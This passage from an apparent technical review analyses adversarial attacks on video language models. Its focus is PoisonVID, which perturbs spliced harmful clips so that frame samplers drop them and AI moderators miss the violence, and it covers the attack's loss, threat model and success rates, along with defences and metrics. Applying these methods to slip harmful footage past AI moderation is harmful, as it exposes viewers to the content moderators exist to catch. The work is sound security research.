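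Huang and colleagues give more credit to the interaction between images and text. They support this by comparing surrogates that have a Q-Former with LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, which have simpler projectors and can't use the text term. The Q-Former surrogates averaged 54% to 58%, and the other two averaged about 48%. But the advantage was only about 3 points on Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, while it was 8 on VideoChat and 14 on Video-LLaMA. Similar encoders could explain much of that pattern.

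Family resemblance doesn't explain everything, though. LLaVA was no better than BLIP-2 as a surrogate for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with an ASR of 43% against 46%.

The other ablations had smaller effects. Attacking the encoder or the projector alone worked reasonably well, and attacking both worked better. Shifting the balance between them to as much as five to one changed the average ASR by only about two points. Using the bare questions instead of captions that contained the answers lowered the ASR by one point, so the attack hardly depends on knowing the correct answer.

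The size of the perturbation had a much larger effect:

| Limit per colour value (of 255) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR on MSVD-QA | 18% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 70% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, which PoisonVID also uses, I2V-MLLM's attack success rate (ASR) was 32% on Chat-UniVi and 25% on LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Some FMM-Attack perturbations that barely affected LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy still had an ASR of 15% to 19%, so I2V-MLLM's 25% is not far above the ordinary instability of that model.

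### Wrong answers and missed harm

I2V-MLLM's success rate counts wrong answers to ordinary questions. For example, the attack succeeds if the model describes a man who is eating as playing the guitar. Labeling a stabbing as a shooting would also count as a success, but a moderator would still receive an alert. The tests used no harmful footage and included no questions about whether a video was safe, so the 58% doesn't measure how often the attack would evade moderation.

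I2V-MLLM also differs from PoisonVID in perturbing the whole video, so every frame the target samples includes the perturbation. The PoisonVID attacker can perturb only the inserted clip, so under uniform sampling almost all the frames would reach the model unchanged.

In a test closer to moderation, the researchers asked the models to describe the videos they had prepared for question answering. GPT-4o-mini scored the descriptions out of 100 against reference captions. The scores fell from 60 to 22 for Chat-UniVi, from 62 to 38 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 54 to 7 for VideoChat and from 52 to 4 for Video-LLaMA. The damage therefore doesn't depend on the particular question, which matters because an uploader can't know how a moderator will phrase one. But a description that scores 4 out of 100 has almost nothing to do with the video, and it might attract attention that an accurate description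 with one scene missing would not.

Huang and colleagues also report an average ASR of 76% when they combined I2V-MLLM with a one-character change to each question. That result doesn't apply to uploads, because the uploader doesn't write the moderator's question. The character change alone had an ASR of 37%, which again shows how unstable these models' answers are.

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) aims more directly at harmful content. It extracts information from a neural network's feature maps, the intermediate patterns the network computes from an image or video, and uses it to shift the features of a clean video. Like I2V-MLLM, the attack sends no queries to the target. It succeeded more than 70% of the time against traditional video classifiers. That figure isn't comparable with I2V-MLLM's 58%, because labeling a clip is a different task from answering questions about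 it.

The abstract of the CVPR 2026 version of *FeatureFool* also claims that the attack can produce harmful videos that VideoLLMs fail to recognise, but gives no success rate for them. It calls the approach "unprecedented in the video domain". The novelty must be the use of feature maps, because the I2V attack had already used an image model's features against video classifiers without access to the target.

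### Tests on commercial models

Yu and colleagues tested DeBias-Attack on three commercial models from 2024. They prepared still images using ALBEF, asked each model for a short description, and used CLIP to measure how well the images and text matched. The reported success rates were 68% for Claude 3.5, 67% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-4o-mini.

These rates are hard to interpret. An attack counted as successful if the similarity fell below the average for the original images, but roughly half of the original images would normally fall below that average too, so 67% would be a modest effect. The same rule gave only 10.5% for BLIP-2 and 31% for Qwen2-VL, which would mean that most attacked images scored above the average for the originals. The paper does not explain this or report the averages for the original images, which would help to resolve it.

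Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested a commercial model on video, so their results do not show whether a perturbation made on a public image model would affect current commercial video systems.

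## Lowering the relevance score of a harmful clip

Splicing a harmful clip into a harmless video works much better against samplers that don't use the moderator's question to select frames than against those that do. This frame replacement attack succeeds about 90% of the time against uniform sampling. In the revised PoisonVID paper, Cao and colleagues report success rates that average about 42% against DKS, 30% against AKS and 17% against FRAG. When a moderator asks about violence, these three samplers rank violent frames near the top, so the answering model receives more of them. PoisonVID is designed to lower the rank of harmful frames by making them look irrelevant to the question.

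### How well frame replacement does against each sampler

Cao and colleagues attribute the differences to the extra rules in DKS and AKS. Skipping near-duplicate frames and spreading the selection over the timeline both limit how many frames a short clip can supply, whereas FRAG ranks frames by relevance alone.

FRAG also starts with more candidate frames from the clip, eight or nine in a two-minute video compared with four for the other two samplers. If FRAG keeps them all, the clip fills about a quarter of the 32 places, while under AKS it can fill at most an eighth. Some of FRAG's advantage may therefore come from its denser pool of candidates rather than its simpler rule.

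The 2025 version of the paper reports separate figures for three VideoLLMs. The samplers rank in the same order on each, but better frame selection helps some answering models much more than others. On LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, frame replacement succeeded 66% of the time with DKS and 11% with FRAG, compared with 29% and 18% on VideoLLaMA2.

A model can still answer incorrectly when the sampler selects harmful frames. In the main experiments, the samplers typically kept 3.5 to 3.8 harmful frames after plain frame replacement, but the models still missed a fair share of the clips, and some of those failures must be due to signal loss.

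### The threat model

The PoisonVID attacker prepares the video without querying the target model, knowing only that the model selects frames mainly by relevance. The attacker replaces a few seconds of the carrier video, at a random position, with the harmful clip.

The attack succeeds if the VideoLLM answers "no" when asked whether the video contains harmful content, so it can succeed even if one or two harmful frames are selected.

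Pixel changes within the 8/255 limit may be visible, but they must leave the event recognisable to people. Cao and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.84 between the original and perturbed clips, where 1 means identical. Random noise under the same limit scores 0.91. They judged the events to be still recognisable but did not test this on recruited viewers. They also leave open whether an attacker who controls only the audio, the metadata or part of each frame could achieve the same effect.

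Zhu and colleagues use PoisonVID videos to study defences, but their threat model is different. Their attacker usually knows how many frames the target samples and may be able to influence the question, so claims in one paper about what an attacker needs to know don't apply to the other.

### The relevance suppression loss

PoisonVID looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that makes the following number, the relevance suppression loss, as small as possible:

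$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSL}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{hl}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{l} r(f_j+\delta,\; q'_k), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The clip has $h$ frames, and adding $\delta$ to the $j$-th frame, $f_j$, gives the perturbed frame. A shadow VideoLLM and a paraphrasing model supply $l$ descriptions of the clip, and the attacker turns each one into a query $q'_k$ of the kind a prompt-guided sampler might use. The score $r$ measures how well a frame matches a query. Because the target's own scorer is unknown, the attacker computes $r$ on a public surrogate, by default BLIP.

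The double sum adds the scores for every pairing of a frame with a description, and dividing by $hl$ gives their mean. A 4-second clip at 24 frames per second has 96 frames, so with five descriptions the loss is the mean of 480 scores. The limit $\epsilon$ is 8/255, as in the threat model.

The attacker minimises the loss by gradient-based optimisation on the surrogate. The gradient of the loss is the mean of the gradients for each pairing of a frame with a description, so a pixel change that lowers the score for one pair but raises it for most others tends to cancel out. The target model doesn't process the video until the attacker uploads the finished version, so the feedback in what Cao and colleagues call a closed loop comes only from the surrogate.

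### Why the attacker minimises a mean

The attacker wants the harmful frames to rank too low for the sampler to select them. That depends on the scores of the carrier's frames, the number of frames the sampler keeps and any extra rules for redundancy or coverage, most of which the attacker doesn't know. Rank is also hard to optimise because it changes only when one frame's score passes another's. A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the rank the same, so it provides no gradient.

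The mean avoids both problems because it changes smoothly with the pixels and requires no guess about the cutoff. Under a plain top-N rule, lowering a harmful frame's score can never improve its rank, regardless of the other frames' scores. The attacker can therefore lower the scores as far as possible and hope they fall below the cutoff.

Cao and colleagues justify the mean partly by assuming that the attacker never sees the carrier, but their threat model doesn't require this, since the attacker inserts the clip into a carrier before uploading it. A more useful justification is that leaving the carrier's scores out of the loss yields a perturbation that isn't tied to one carrier or one position in it.

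A low mean doesn't guarantee that every frame scores low. If three frames score 0.01 and a fourth scores 0.90, the mean is only 0.23, but a sampler that ranks frames by relevance would probably still select the fourth. Averaging over descriptions has the same weakness, because the perturbation may work against most phrasings of an event but fail against the one closest to the moderator's question.

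### Why one perturbation can cover the whole clip

The attacker can't tell which frames of the clip will become candidates, so PoisonVID perturbs all of them, adding the same $\delta$ to each. Optimising a separate perturbation for each of 96 frames would mean finding 96 times as many values, which Cao and colleagues consider unnecessary and too computationally demanding.

A shared perturbation can work because the frames of a short clip are usually similar, and the same descriptions apply to all of them. It also doesn't flicker, so viewers see a faint, fixed texture over the footage.

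In a test on the selection stage, the shared perturbation lowered the harmful frames' relevance to 0.0003, while random noise under the same limit left it at 0.99. The test seems to have used BLIP, the surrogate on which the attacker optimised the perturbation. The result is good evidence that one perturbation is enough to lower the scores on the surrogate, but it doesn't show how far they fall on a different scorer.

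Using a separate perturbation for each frame could in principle achieve at least as low a loss, because using the same one for every frame is a special case. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) uses a different perturbation for each frame in an attack meant to make video models answer questions wrongly. According to the same paper, perturbing only certain frames may fail when models sample frames differently. PoisonVID deals with that problem by perturbing every frame.

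The 2025 version of the PoisonVID paper calls $\delta$ a "universal" perturbation. In other work, that word usually means one perturbation that works on many unrelated images. Here the attacker optimises a new one for each clip, and the revised paper uses the clearer term "video-level" in its algorithm.

### A small example

Suppose a sampler has eight candidate frames and keeps the three with the highest scores. Two are harmful and score 0.95 and 0.90. The six harmless ones score 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The table shows what happens as the harmful scores change, with harmful frames in bold.

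| Situation | Harmful frames' scores | Frames kept (3 of 8) | Harmful frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.95 and 0.90 | **0.95**, **0.90**, 0.60 | 2 |
| After the attack | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 | 0 |
| After a partial recovery | 0.58 and 0.45 | 0.60, **0.58**, 0.55 | 1 |

Before the attack, the harmful frames take two of the three places. After the attack lowers both their scores to 0.01, harmless frames fill all three, and the answering model receives no evidence of the event. Scores of 0.39 would have had the same result, because the third-best harmless frame scores 0.40. Lowering them further doesn't change the selection, but it gives the attacker a margin if something later raises the scores.

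Resizing or recompressing an upload can damage the perturbation and raise the scores of harmful frames. In the last row, the cutoff is now 0.55. One harmful frame recovers to 0.58 and is selected again, though its score is still far below the original 0.95. The other recovers only to 0.45 and is not selected. A defence can therefore bring harmful frames back without restoring their original scores, but even a large rise from 0.01 can fail to bring a frame back if its score stays below the cutoff.

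Suppose the sampler keeps seven of the eight frames. Before the attack, it drops only the harmless frame that scores 0.10. After the attack, the two harmful frames have the lowest scores, but the sampler drops only one of them. No perturbation could exclude both, because there are only six harmless frames to fill seven places. After the partial recovery, the sampler keeps both harmful frames.

### The effect of the selection budget

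The example shows why the number of frames kept matters mainly relative to the size of the pool. Cao and colleagues tested this on AKS with about 136 candidate frames, four of them from the harmful clip. They changed only the budget $N$ and counted how many harmful frames AKS kept. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected number if a sampler picked frames at random.

| Frames kept ($N$) | Share of the pool | Harmful frames, no perturbation | Harmful frames, with perturbation | Expected by chance |
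|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 24% | 1.69 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.86 | 1.31 | 1.88 |
| 128 | 94% | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.76 |

At 32 and 64 frames, AKS normally keeps more harmful frames than random sampling would, as expected of a sampler guided by the question. With the perturbation, it keeps fewer than random sampling would, so a moderator would see more of the harmful clip by picking frames at random.

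At 128 frames, AKS leaves out only about eight frames, so under a plain ranking a harmful frame would have to score among the lowest eight to be left out. This is hard for the attack to achieve because many harmless frames also score close to zero against a description of violence.

The result at 16 frames is puzzling. Cao and colleagues say that the attack has nothing to remove because AKS keeps no harmful frames. But unperturbed harmful frames score about 0.99, and even when AKS spreads its budget over the timeline, it should normally pick the best frame in the part that contains the clip. The count of zero is lower than chance would give and may reflect how they implemented the sampler. They note that these measurements come from their own reimplementation at a reduced scale. The row shouldn't be taken as evidence that a small budget protects the attacker or the moderator.

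The coverage rule may also explain why some harmful frames are still selected at 32 and 64. Once they no longer stand out, AKS is more likely to divide the timeline and select from each part. If harmful frames make up most of one part, AKS may have to select one despite its low score.

In the main experiments, the pools were smaller, between 60 and 130 frames, so a budget of 32 frames was roughly a quarter to a half of the pool. At one candidate per second, a ten-minute video has 600 candidates, and 32 frames are about 5% of them. With hundreds of harmless frames in the pool, a harmful frame's score doesn't have to fall as far before the frame drops out of the top 32 in a plain ranking.

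A moderator could respond by keeping almost every candidate frame. Cao and colleagues object that this loses the efficiency prompt-guided sampling was meant to provide, and that many VideoLLMs can't accept so many frames. They also argue that detection depends on the proportion of harmful frames in the input, not their number. If so, a larger budget might not help much even when the model can handle it. For example, 3.25 harmful frames out of 128 is about 2.5%, a smaller proportion than the one frame in 32 that models often miss under uniform sampling. The budget test measured how many harmful frames were selected, not how the models answered, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would improve detection.

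### Earlier attacks on ranked search

*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how to raise or lower a chosen image's rank in search results with small perturbations. It suggested that the attack could work without access to the target model because the perturbations transferred between models. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the work with more datasets and better defences.

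Their "candidate attack" is the closest precedent for PoisonVID. It perturbs an image $c$ so that it ranks low for a whole set of queries $Q$. Since a rank has no useful gradient, the attack minimises a substitute:

$$L_{\text{CA-}}(\tilde c) = \sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\big[d(q,x)-d(q,\tilde c)\big]_+.$$

Here $\tilde c$ is the perturbed image, $X$ is the database, and $d$ is the distance between two images in the ranking model's feature space, where a smaller distance means a higher rank. The brackets set negative values to zero, so a database image adds to the loss only while it ranks below $\tilde c$. The loss reaches zero once $\tilde c$ ranks last for every query.

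This loss compares the image with every candidate it competes against. PoisonVID makes no such comparison because the attacker doesn't know the target's candidate pool or scores. In the eight-frame example, a comparative loss would reach zero once both harmful frames scored below 0.10, the lowest harmless score. PoisonVID's loss keeps falling as the harmful frames' scores drop further. That further drop may be unnecessary, but it can also create a margin that protects the attack if the scores partly recover.

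The ranking experiments also show that one perturbation can work against several queries at once. Zhou and colleagues took bird photographs that ranked in the top 1% and perturbed them by at most 2/255. The photographs fell to around the 99.6th percentile, where 100 is the bottom of the list, when the perturbation targeted one query, and to the 98.7th on average when it targeted ten. On handwritten digits, a limit of 8/255 moved images only to about the 5th percentile, so the same kind of attack can be very effective on one model and dataset and weak on another. These attacks were white-box, so the results provide little evidence about transfer.

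Training the ranking model to resist such attacks helped considerably on the bird photographs. With the best defence, the images fell only to about the 5th percentile. But the share of ordinary searches with a correct top result dropped from 53.9% to 27.5%. A platform that trained its frame scorer this way might lose a similar amount of accuracy, though a scorer that matches images with text could behave differently.

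A seller in an online shop normally wants a high rank for their own product, and would want a low rank only for a competitor's product, whose image the seller may not be able to edit. An uploader who wants to hide a clip controls the file that has to rank low, and so can get the access the attack requires much more easily.

QAIR, another attack on retrieval, perturbs the query image to replace the top search results, but an uploader can't alter a moderator's written question. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov on retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents found by a search. That attack adds a "blocker" document designed to be retrieved and stop the model from answering. PoisonVID instead works by keeping material out of the model's input.

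### What "poisoning" means here

PoisonVID doesn't change training data or weights, so it would usually be called an evasion attack, meaning one that changes an input to a trained model.

Cao and colleagues call a video "poisoned" when it contains the perturbed clip, meaning that the attacker has contaminated the pool of frames the sampler chooses from. The same moderator would still process other videos normally. Auditing the training data would not reveal the attack, and retraining on clean data would not by itself remove the weakness, because the scorer would still respond to small changes in the pixels.

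## Paraphrased descriptions as the attack's target

The PoisonVID attacker never sees the moderator's question, so the attack has to lower the harmful clip's score against other text. A perturbation that works for one sentence may fail when the moderator uses different words. Cao and colleagues therefore optimise each perturbation against a depiction set, a handful of paraphrased descriptions of the same clip.

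### Why one caption may not be enough

Earlier attacks on models that match images with captions had the same problem. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) perturbed photographs on ALBEF using Co-Attack, an older method that pushes an image away from a single caption. Each photograph in the dataset has five captions. Of the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, 50% still matched a caption the attack had not used when tested on TCL, as did 41% and 43% on the two CLIP models.

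Lu and colleagues conclude that the extra captions cause about half of all transfer failures. Their percentages don't quite show that, because they are shares of the adversarial images that succeeded on ALBEF, not of the failures. An appendix also points to another cause. Of the images that no longer matched Co-Attack's caption on ALBEF, 59% still matched that same caption on TCL, so a change of wording can't explain those failures.

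Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) pushes the image away from about five captions at once, using five image sizes, and also changes a word in the caption. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA moved the correct caption out of first place for 45% of images on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF, compared with 15% for Co-Attack. On the CLIP model with a transformer encoder, SGA reached only 33%, compared with 24% for Co-Attack and 31% for a simpler attack that perturbed image and text separately.

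In a separate test on that CLIP model, using more than one extra caption raised the success rate, but the gain soon levelled off. A varied set of captions therefore seems to help, mostly against models related to the surrogate.

### Building a depiction set

PoisonVID's attacker has no ready-made captions and has to generate them. A shadow VideoLLM, a public model used in place of the moderator's, writes a base description of the clip. A language model then rewrites that description about 50 times. In the 2025 version of the paper, these two models were LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 and GPT-4o-mini.

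A filter computes the cosine similarity between the BLIP text embeddings of each rewrite and the base description. It discards rewrites that score below 0.7, and the attacker keeps the five most similar of the rest.

The filter is meant to remove rewrites that change the event, because they would push the perturbation towards something the clip doesn't show. When Cao and colleagues examined 260 rewrites from six clips, one for each category of harm, the filter had nothing to remove, since none scored below 0.7. The median was 0.953, and the five that the attack used scored at least 0.964 on every clip.

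Because the attacker keeps only the top five rewrites, the threshold affects the result only if fewer than five pass it. For each of the six clips, any threshold from 0 to 0.96 gave the same set of rewrites. At 0.98, four of the six sets changed. The success rates therefore don't depend on a carefully chosen threshold.

A drawback of the top-five rule is that it picks the five rewrites closest to the original out of about 50, even though the 2025 version says the paraphrases are meant to provide lexical diversity.

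### Checking the descriptions

Three authors checked the descriptions independently. They did this themselves to avoid exposing anyone else to the footage. They first compared the base description of each of the 60 clips with the clip, and judged 56 to be correct. The other four named a related act, such as a robbery instead of an assault.

The raters then judged whether 900 rewrites described the same event as their base descriptions. Each clip had five paraphrases from the depiction set, the five lowest-scoring candidates, and five rewrites in which the language model had deliberately changed the event. The raters saw the rewrites in random order, without similarity scores or group labels.

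| Rewrites (300 in each group) | Mean similarity to base description | Judged to describe the same event |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases the attack used | 0.98 | 97.2% |
| Lowest-scoring candidates | 0.87 | 93.7% |
| Deliberately altered rewrites | 0.61 | 12.6% |

The raters agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A cutoff of 0.7 matched the majority's judgment on 94.4% of the rewrites. This test may overstate the filter's accuracy, because few rewrites fell between the clearly faithful and the clearly altered. It also gives little evidence of how the filter handles a sentence that keeps almost every word of the original but changes the one that names the act.

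The 97.2% figure measures faithfulness to the base description, which may itself be wrong. If the captioner calls an assault a robbery, a good paraphrase also calls it a robbery and can score 0.98. The filter compares the two texts without using the clip, so no threshold could reveal the mistake. A rewrite that happened to name the right act would probably score lower. If paraphrasing errors are equally common for correct and incorrect captions, about 91% of the descriptions in the depiction sets name the event correctly.

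Cao and colleagues acknowledge that captioning is the weaker of the two steps, and they expect the attack to work less well on material that the captioner describes poorly. They don't report whether the attack did worse on the four clips with wrong captions. The effect of a wrong caption might be small, since a perturbation that hides a robbery could also lower the score for a similar-looking assault.

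### One description against five

To test whether the paraphrases help, Cao and colleagues compared perturbations optimised against the depiction set with perturbations optimised against a single description. They measured eviction, the share of harmful frames that a perturbation removes from those the sampler would otherwise keep. Each comparison used the same carrier and insertion point, with 72 pairs of videos for each kind of perturbation. The sampler scored the frames against four descriptions that neither optimisation had used.

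Against AKS, the depiction set removed 54% of the harmful frames from the selection, and the single description removed 49%. AKS normally keeps 1.69 harmful frames per video on average, so the difference is less than a tenth of a frame per video.

The depiction set did better on all four test descriptions, but this is weak evidence because, if the two methods were equally good and the four results were independent, one of them would still do better on all four one time in eight. Cao and colleagues also report that the depiction set's results varied less between descriptions (a standard deviation of 7.6 points, versus 8.6 for the other method). With only four descriptions, I wouldn't draw any conclusion from that difference.

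Most of the eviction therefore doesn't depend on paraphrasing, and some of it doesn't depend on text at all. In a separate test, an attack that only pushed each frame's embedding away from its original value evicted about a third of the harmful frames, while PoisonVID evicted over half. Giving the optimiser any description of the event seems to matter more than using five descriptions instead of one.

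The similarity of the five sentences may explain the small gain. For a scorer like CLIP, let $v$ be the frame's vector and $t_k$ the vector of the $k$-th description, all of length 1. The mean score over $l$ descriptions is

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{k=1}^{l} v\cdot t_k = v\cdot \bar t, \qquad \bar t = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{k=1}^{l} t_k.$$

Lowering the mean similarity score across the descriptions is the same as lowering the score against their average, $\bar t$. If the descriptions emphasise different things, $\bar t$ differs from each of them, and the perturbation has to lower the similarity to what they share. But if each has a similarity of at least 0.964 to the base description, $\bar t$ points within about 15 degrees of it, and the optimiser has almost the same target as with the base description alone.

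The argument is only approximate for PoisonVID, because BLIP scores the frame and the words jointly, and two sentences with similar embeddings can still produce somewhat different gradients. Paraphrasing could therefore help slightly, which roughly matches the result of the AKS test.

Neither kind of perturbation made DKS drop any harmful frames, whichever description the sampler used. AKS uses the attacker's surrogate, BLIP, by default, but DKS uses CLIP. Using five wordings of a description evidently doesn't make up for a different scoring model. As in the budget test, the researchers used their own versions of the samplers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the original code.

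### Questions the attacker did not write

The four test descriptions weren't used to create the perturbation, but the shadow VideoLLM had written them from the same clip as the depiction set. The perturbation could have worked on them because both sets reflected how that model tends to describe videos. A real moderator would also choose a question before seeing the clip, and would probably ask something much more general.

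Cao and colleagues addressed both points by giving AKS a plain question, such as whether the video contains violence. Over 36 pairs, the perturbation removed 73% of the harmful frames from the sampler's selection, compared with 61% when the sampler used a caption of the clip. They suggest that a general question separates the scores of harmful and harmless frames less sharply, so a smaller drop in the harmful frames' scores is enough to remove them.

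This prompt test is the most useful for judging the threat because its question comes closest to what a moderator might ask. It shows that the attack doesn't depend on the sampler using the shadow model's phrasing, but not that the depiction set is responsible, because Cao and colleagues report no result for a single description on the plain question. Their explanation would also apply to a perturbation made from a single description, since a harmful frame's lead before the attack depends on the question, not on how the attacker prepared the perturbation.

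A moderator could also ask the model to describe or summarise a video instead of asking a yes-or-no question. On violent clips, averaged over six VideoLLMs and three samplers, PoisonVID succeeded 88% of the time with a yes-or-no question, 95% with a request for a description and 94% with a request for a summary. The rates may be higher for open requests even if the perturbation works no better on them, because a request that doesn't mention violence does little to steer a prompt-guided sampler towards violent frames and makes it easier for the model to leave the scene out.

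### Larger gains from more varied prompts

Other researchers have found much larger benefits from optimising against several texts. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether one perturbed image could mislead a model whatever the prompt, which they call cross-prompt transferability. They tried to make image-language models answer "unknown" to every request, including questions about the image, classification and captioning, and counted an attack as successful only if the output matched that word exactly.

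The table shows their success rates on Flamingo, one of the three models they tested, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Prompts used in optimisation | General questions | Questions about the image | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| Ten, with learned changes (CroPA) | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

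Going from one prompt to ten added 40 points, while PoisonVID gained 5 points from using five descriptions. The two measures differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but there are two reasons to expect a larger gain from the ten prompts. They varied in length and meaning and covered different tasks, whereas PoisonVID's descriptions are near-copies of one sentence. Forcing a model to produce an exact word is also harder than lowering a frame's score.

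More prompts soon stopped helping. Luo and colleagues tried up to 100, and found that most of the improvement came between one and five, with little more after ten. Their Cross-Prompt Attack, CroPA, instead makes the existing prompts harder to fool during optimisation:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\;\max_{\delta_t}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_v+\delta_v,\; x_t+\delta_t),\; T\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_v$ the image, $x_t$ the prompt and $T$ the target text. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to output $T$. The image perturbation $\delta_v$ lowers the loss, while $\delta_t$, a change to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, raises it. The attacker then discards $\delta_t$ and uses only the image. PoisonVID instead takes a mean over fixed descriptions, without a second perturbation that raises the loss.

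Luo and colleagues converted the altered vectors back into words and found that each was still closest to its original word. The changes therefore cover variations that ordinary paraphrases can't express.

*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reproduced CroPA's main results, including the rapid levelling off as prompts were added, and noted its poor results on some classification and captioning tests. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) attributes such failures to the image's original content, which often remains more probable in the model's output than the target word. For example, the model may still output "cat" for an image of a cat when the attacker wants "dog". PoisonVID doesn't need to replace the original content with anything in particular, which may be why one description already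 works fairly well.

CroPA's attacks worked across prompts but rarely transferred between models. Their success rate was near zero between models with very different architectures and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which are closely related. This is consistent with PoisonVID's failure to evict frames from DKS.

More recent work tests a wider range of prompts. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) adapts adversarial images to the prompt and tests each image on 20 to 180 prompts, half private and half general. *GhostPrompt* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which a single adversarial text works across unseen images. PoisonVID's comparison of one description with five would be more informative if it used a similar range of independently written questions.

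Defenders can use paraphrases too. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence against adversarial images in which the user's question is reworded with synonyms and short substitutions, while negations, quantities, names and the type of question stay the same. Such small changes probably wouldn't bring back most of the missing frames for a moderator using AKS, since even a perturbation optimised against one description removed about half of them on descriptions that weren't used to optimise it.

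## How attack success is measured

Researchers use the term "attack success rate" (ASR) for three rates with different denominators and different definitions of success. An ASR of 90% can mean that a model missed the violence in 90 of 100 violent videos, gave wrong answers to 90 of 100 questions it had previously answered correctly, or complied with 90 of 100 requests it should have refused.

### Three rates with one name

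In the PoisonVID paper, Cao and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attacked videos in which the VideoLLM fails to recognise the inserted harmful content. This rate includes videos the model would have missed without any perturbation.

For I2V-MLLM, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions that the model answers incorrectly after the attack, counting only questions it answered correctly on the original video. With no attack, this rate is zero by definition.

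Studies of compliance measure how often a model produces harmful text on request. Two recent examples are *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (Wang, He and colleagues, CVPR 2026). Both report the share of harmful requests that produce harmful text, and both use a separate language model to judge the replies.

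| Attacker's goal | Denominator | What counts as a success | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | All attacked harmful videos | The model does not report the harm | Depends on the study |
| Wrong answer | Questions answered correctly before the attack | The new answer does not match the reference | Probably a success |
| Compliance | All harmful requests | The judge rates the reply as harmful | A failure |

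Using the same denominator can make two of these rates look more alike. For LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 with the DKS sampler, the missed-harm ASR was 55% for spliced videos without a perturbation and 93% with one. If every video missed without the perturbation was also missed with it, then out of every 100 videos, the perturbation made the model miss 38 of the 45 it would otherwise have caught. That is 84% of the videos caught without the perturbation, which is the denominator used for wrong answers. This rate still can't be compared with I2V-MLLM's 58%, because overlooking a violent scene and misnaming an everyday action are different failures.

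### Detection, recovery and eviction

A defence can be measured by how much it lowers the ASR, or by how many missed videos it recovers. Zhu and colleagues use the second measure, the harmful detection rate (HDR). If $M$ is the set of harmful videos that the undefended model missed, then for a defence $d$,

$$\text{HDR}(d) = \frac{\text{videos in } M \text{ that the model detects with } d}{\text{all videos in } M}.$$

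Suppose a model misses 90 of 100 attacked videos, and a defence lets it detect nine of those 90. The HDR is 9/90, or 10%. If the model still detects the other ten videos, it now misses 81, so the ASR falls from 90% to 81%.

A defence can also damage evidence that the model was using. If it recovers the same nine videos but causes the model to miss three of the earlier ten, the HDR is still 10%, while the ASR falls only to 84%. In general,

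$$\text{ASR}_{\text{after}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}\,(1-\text{HDR}) + (1-\text{ASR}_{\text{before}})\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the share of earlier detections that the defence loses. Zhu and colleagues tested only videos that had already fooled the model, so their HDRs contain no information about $\ell$.

The tests also used only harmful videos. A defence that made the model answer "yes" to everything would score an HDR of 100%, so HDR needs to be reported alongside the false-alarm rate on harmless videos.

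Eviction measures what happens at the frame sampler, before the VideoLLM answers. If a sampler keeps $n_0$ harmful frames without the perturbation and $n_1$ with it, counted over the same set of videos, then

$$\text{eviction} = 1 - \frac{n_1}{n_0}.$$

In one test on 48 pairs of videos, AKS kept 1.69 harmful frames per video without the perturbation and 0.71 with it, an eviction rate of 58%. The share of videos that went unreported can differ from this rate, because the model's answer also depends on how it interprets the frames it receives.

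### Choices that move a score

In the PoisonVID paper, the baseline ASR for spliced but unperturbed videos, averaged over the six categories of harm, ranges from 11% to 55% across the 18 combinations of sampler and model. The perturbation's contribution to an ASR of 90% can therefore vary widely. All six models judged every harmless carrier to be harmless, which suggests that they were responding to the spliced clip when they did report harm.

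HDR has a baseline of zero because every video starts out as a miss. Zhu and colleagues conclude that any HDR above zero comes from the defence alone. They turned off random sampling in the models' answers, which rules out one source of chance variation. But the small pixel changes from any harmless edit could still turn some borderline "no" answers into "yes", and HDR counts changes only in that direction. Applying a trivial edit to the same videos would show how much of a low HDR comes from such changes.

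PoisonVID succeeded more often with open requests than with yes-or-no questions. The gap was especially large on InternVL3.5-8B with DKS, where its success rate on violent videos rose from 73% for a yes-or-no question to 94% for a description. Cao and colleagues also tried a conversation in which they asked the model to detect the harm, describe it, and then check again with guidance. They report that the success rate was at least as high as with a single question. That holds for 46 of the 54 combinations of model, sampler and category, and the rate rose by about 2.5 points on average.

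A prompt-guided sampler also needs a query, which can differ from the question the VideoLLM answers. In the main PoisonVID experiments, the sampler scored frames against a caption of the harmful clip. That caption provides more information than a real moderator would have, and it probably lowers the attack success rate of plain frame replacement in particular.

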